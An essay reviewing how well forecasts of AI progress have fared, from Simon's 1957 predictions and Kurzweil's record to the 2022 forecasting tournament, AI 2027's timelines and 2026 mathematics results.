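In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, said that some machines could already think, learn and create. He also made four predictions for the next ten years (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

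| Simon's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved a conjecture from the 1930s |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
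| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | It never happened |

For the two predictions with a reasonably clear date, Simon's ten years turned into about forty.

Other pioneers gave dates for machines with general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources to read these forecasts in context. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. He thought it would then design better machines and people would no longer need to work. In 1962 he expected all this within 16 years, by 1978. In 1970 he expected it in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

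Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he went further, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks the forecast is less bold in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. That reading seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs. So Simon's claim about capability was as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong. His forecast of who would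 do which jobs in 1980 was much more accurate, but partly because the machines he predicted had not been built.

The most extreme quotation of the period comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quotation is probably unreliable, because Minsky denied saying it and the article made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

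Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the famous ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. The median answer, between 1992 and 2022, was too early, but the 42% who expected a longer wait have been right so far.

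AI researchers have not promised human-level machines in every decade since the 1950s. Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. By 1986, one of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

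### Is AI always twenty years away?

The main evidence for the joke that AI is always twenty years away comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. But 34% of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and 39% of the non-expert ones (13 of 33) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that current forecasts looked just like past failures. They also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save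 them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding about experts rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant something like unexplained expert judgement. Good, Kurzweil and three others were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the data by profession:

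| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers. Still, researchers who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This could be because they know more, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

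The resemblance to failed predictions is weak evidence too. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was a failure, and there were no successes to compare with. A prediction made in 2010 for 2030 looks the same as one made in 1970 for 1990, but it could still come true. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

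Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument has held up better than their data. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast human-level AI don't find out for decades. Forecasters can also predict "grind", or steady work by many people, more easily than "insight". Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur.

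### Ray Kurzweil's record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Estimates of how many came true vary widely between assessors.

| Scorer | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 from the 1999 book | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 from the 1999 book | 42% |
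| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* breaks down the first figure: Kurzweil judged 89 of the 108 predictions entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* reports the scoring he organised, in which the nine volunteers judged 46% of the predictions wrong and could not decide on the rest. Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at only 7%.

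Some of the gap comes from how scorers divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Counting the statements separately makes Kurzweil half right about roads, even though a car company that relied on his forecast would have planned for intelligent roads that weren't in use.

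The same book made predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers scored 105 of them. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that these did considerably worse than the earlier predictions, with more than half rated strongly wrong. A reader of the earlier assessment noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done better on software. Live captions and spoken machine translation, for instance, became practical only shortly before 2019, and extending 1999 trends would not have predicted them.

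Kurzweil has also consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which means passing for a human in conversation. This once seemed extreme but no longer does, because by the start of this year forecasters on Metaculus expected full AGI in about 2030. Kurzweil got most of the details wrong, but he may turn out to be about right on the most important question, which is when AI will match human intelligence.

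### The 2022 tournament

By the early 2020s, the direction of error had reversed. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test results with what happened. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

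A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament ended in October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

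| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each percentage counts as a single forecast, the average Brier score on these four questions is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

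Language models got better at almost everything at once, so these errors aren't independent, and the table may count one large mistake four times. Even so, the superforecasters gave the olympiad result alone a 2.3% chance, so they can't have thought all four results together were more likely than that.

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake, because the same people were too optimistic about clean energy. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Older forecasts of information technology also did better than forecasts of physical technology, so the contrast between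 AI and clean energy may not be due to chance.

### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters knew about ChatGPT and reasoning models by 2025, but they still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. That year, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem at 20% by 2030 and, as Murphy and colleagues report, 60% by 2040. Those forecasts imply an even chance by the late 2030s. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

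On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by one of its unreleased systems, that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI had set as many as 10,000 agents to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

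Forecasters then underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several proof-checking programs.

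When an event given a 20% chance happens, it is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because one in five such events should happen. Two surprises in the same direction within three months, after the misses of 2022, are harder to explain as luck.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark gives similar evidence. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on its three easier tiers by 2030, and 23% expected at least 90%. On the fourth and hardest tier, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The forecasts were for the easier tiers, but a system that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems should do well on those too.

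AI has advanced almost as fast in programming. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure, took people 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result covered more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected, with over seven months of the year left.

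### How *AI 2027* has done

Some forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The scenario included many numbers that anyone could check, and the AI Futures Project graded its own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
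|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The clearest failure was the forecast for the SWE-bench score, which rose from 72% by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario had assumed, partly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start. Overall, the group estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event that *AI 2027* predicted for the start of 2027, 21 months after it came out, would take 32 months and happen at the end of that year.

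The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged by category because seven of its 15 individual predictions were about computing power. The mean of the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Correcting an error in the group's published curve matters even more. On METR's measure, progress was at 66% of the pace of the published curve but 104% of the pace the group's model implied. By August the group's overall estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

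When *AI 2027* came out, its writers already expected events to take longer than the scenario showed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes a post in which Kokotajlo explained this and added that their timelines had since lengthened slightly. At that point the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. By November 2026 its forecasters all expected that an AI system would outperform the best human researchers in 2027, unless somebody slowed development. The milestones differ a little, but a forecast that moves several years later and then back again within about a year should have a margin of error of at least several years.

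The model behind *AI 2027* implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks three working weeks long, or about 120 hours, with 80% reliability. The expert panel's comparable forecast was 3.4 hours, about 35 times lower. METR's result in May makes the panel's figure look far too low, but the record would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by December.

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that account almost entirely right, though Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The post also lists some misses: AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, the United States restricted chip exports to China about two years earlier than he expected,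 and a predicted rise in AI-written propaganda did not happen.

### Driverless cars and jobs

Driverless cars are the best-known example of AI arriving later than forecast. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

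Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, but California had just barred its cars from freeways. Brin's forecast that the technology would work for the public was only a few years early. People who expected it to replace ordinary driving soon afterwards made a much larger error.

When predicting AI's effect on jobs, forecasters have often confused a task with an occupation. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. Hinton was thinking of reading scans, which AI now does well in many tests, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result.

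Most recent predictions about jobs and growth can't be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear but gives no date in the passage they quote. They also cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but he was describing a hope when he called 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario". Few of the people predicting large effects had said they would arrive by 2025. The studies available to Murphy and colleagues that year found small effects on total employment, with some signs of less hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

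### Do people underestimate capability and overestimate impact?

Forecasters may expect too little of AI's abilities and too much of its effects. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast fits this pattern, since AI won at Diplomacy earlier than he forecast and the propaganda he forecast did not come. There is also good reason to expect the pattern, because a laboratory can raise a test score by itself, while changing an occupation requires thousands of employers, customers and regulators to act. Scores are especially easy to raise in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers during training.

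But the forecasts of capability that proved too low came largely from surveys of experts and superforecasters, while the forecasts of impact that proved too high came from entrepreneurs and prominent enthusiasts, whose boldest remarks are the ones people remember. A fair test would need the same people to forecast both capability and impact.

The AI Futures Project cites one such test, which had the opposite result. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. *AI 2027* also overestimated the score and underestimated revenue, though its revenue figure was close.

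The expert panel also underestimated the money going into AI. Its median expert expected private investment in AI worldwide to reach $260 billion a year by 2030, twice the 2024 level. American investment alone was $286 billion in 2025. (The two figures may not count quite the same deals, but the gap in timing is five years.)

Revenue and investment don't measure productivity or employment, because companies can spend heavily on AI before they get much out of it. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that surveyed forecasters have underestimated AI's performance in mathematics and on most other tests, while enthusiasts have predicted driverless cars and the end of particular jobs too early. Nobody has yet shown that careful forecasters overestimate AI's economic effects, so this record gives no reason to think that the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth in the late 2040s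 is too high.

### Does accuracy now predict accuracy later?

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament participants who did best on short-term questions agreed about the distant future, which would have been a reason to trust their long-term forecasts. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

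This result shows that accurate forecasters don't share a view of the long term, but one group's long-term view could still be better, and nobody will know for decades. A real link between short-term skill and long-term views could also easily have gone undetected, because the participants showed little skill and differed little in accuracy. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. Many of the questions were about slow-moving subjects or unlikely events, which suit such rules.

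Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the best forecaster. The participants' median answer was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat extending the trend. The median was also badly wrong on AI, because averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everybody makes.

The next substantial check on these forecasts will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been less wrong than the superforecasters about AGI, as they were about the tests.

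Until then, forecasters have to decide how much a surprise on one task should change their expectations for everything else. Chess shows the risk of changing them too much. Many early AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Computers became better than any person at chess in the late 1990s, but general intelligence did not follow. Some people have treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a similar sign. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also thinks that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

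The comparison with chess has limits, because the machine that won in 1997 could only play chess, while today's leading models prove theorems, write software and answer medical questions. A breakthrough in mathematics is therefore better evidence about AI's general ability than a chess victory was, but it is still weak evidence about work that a computer can't check.
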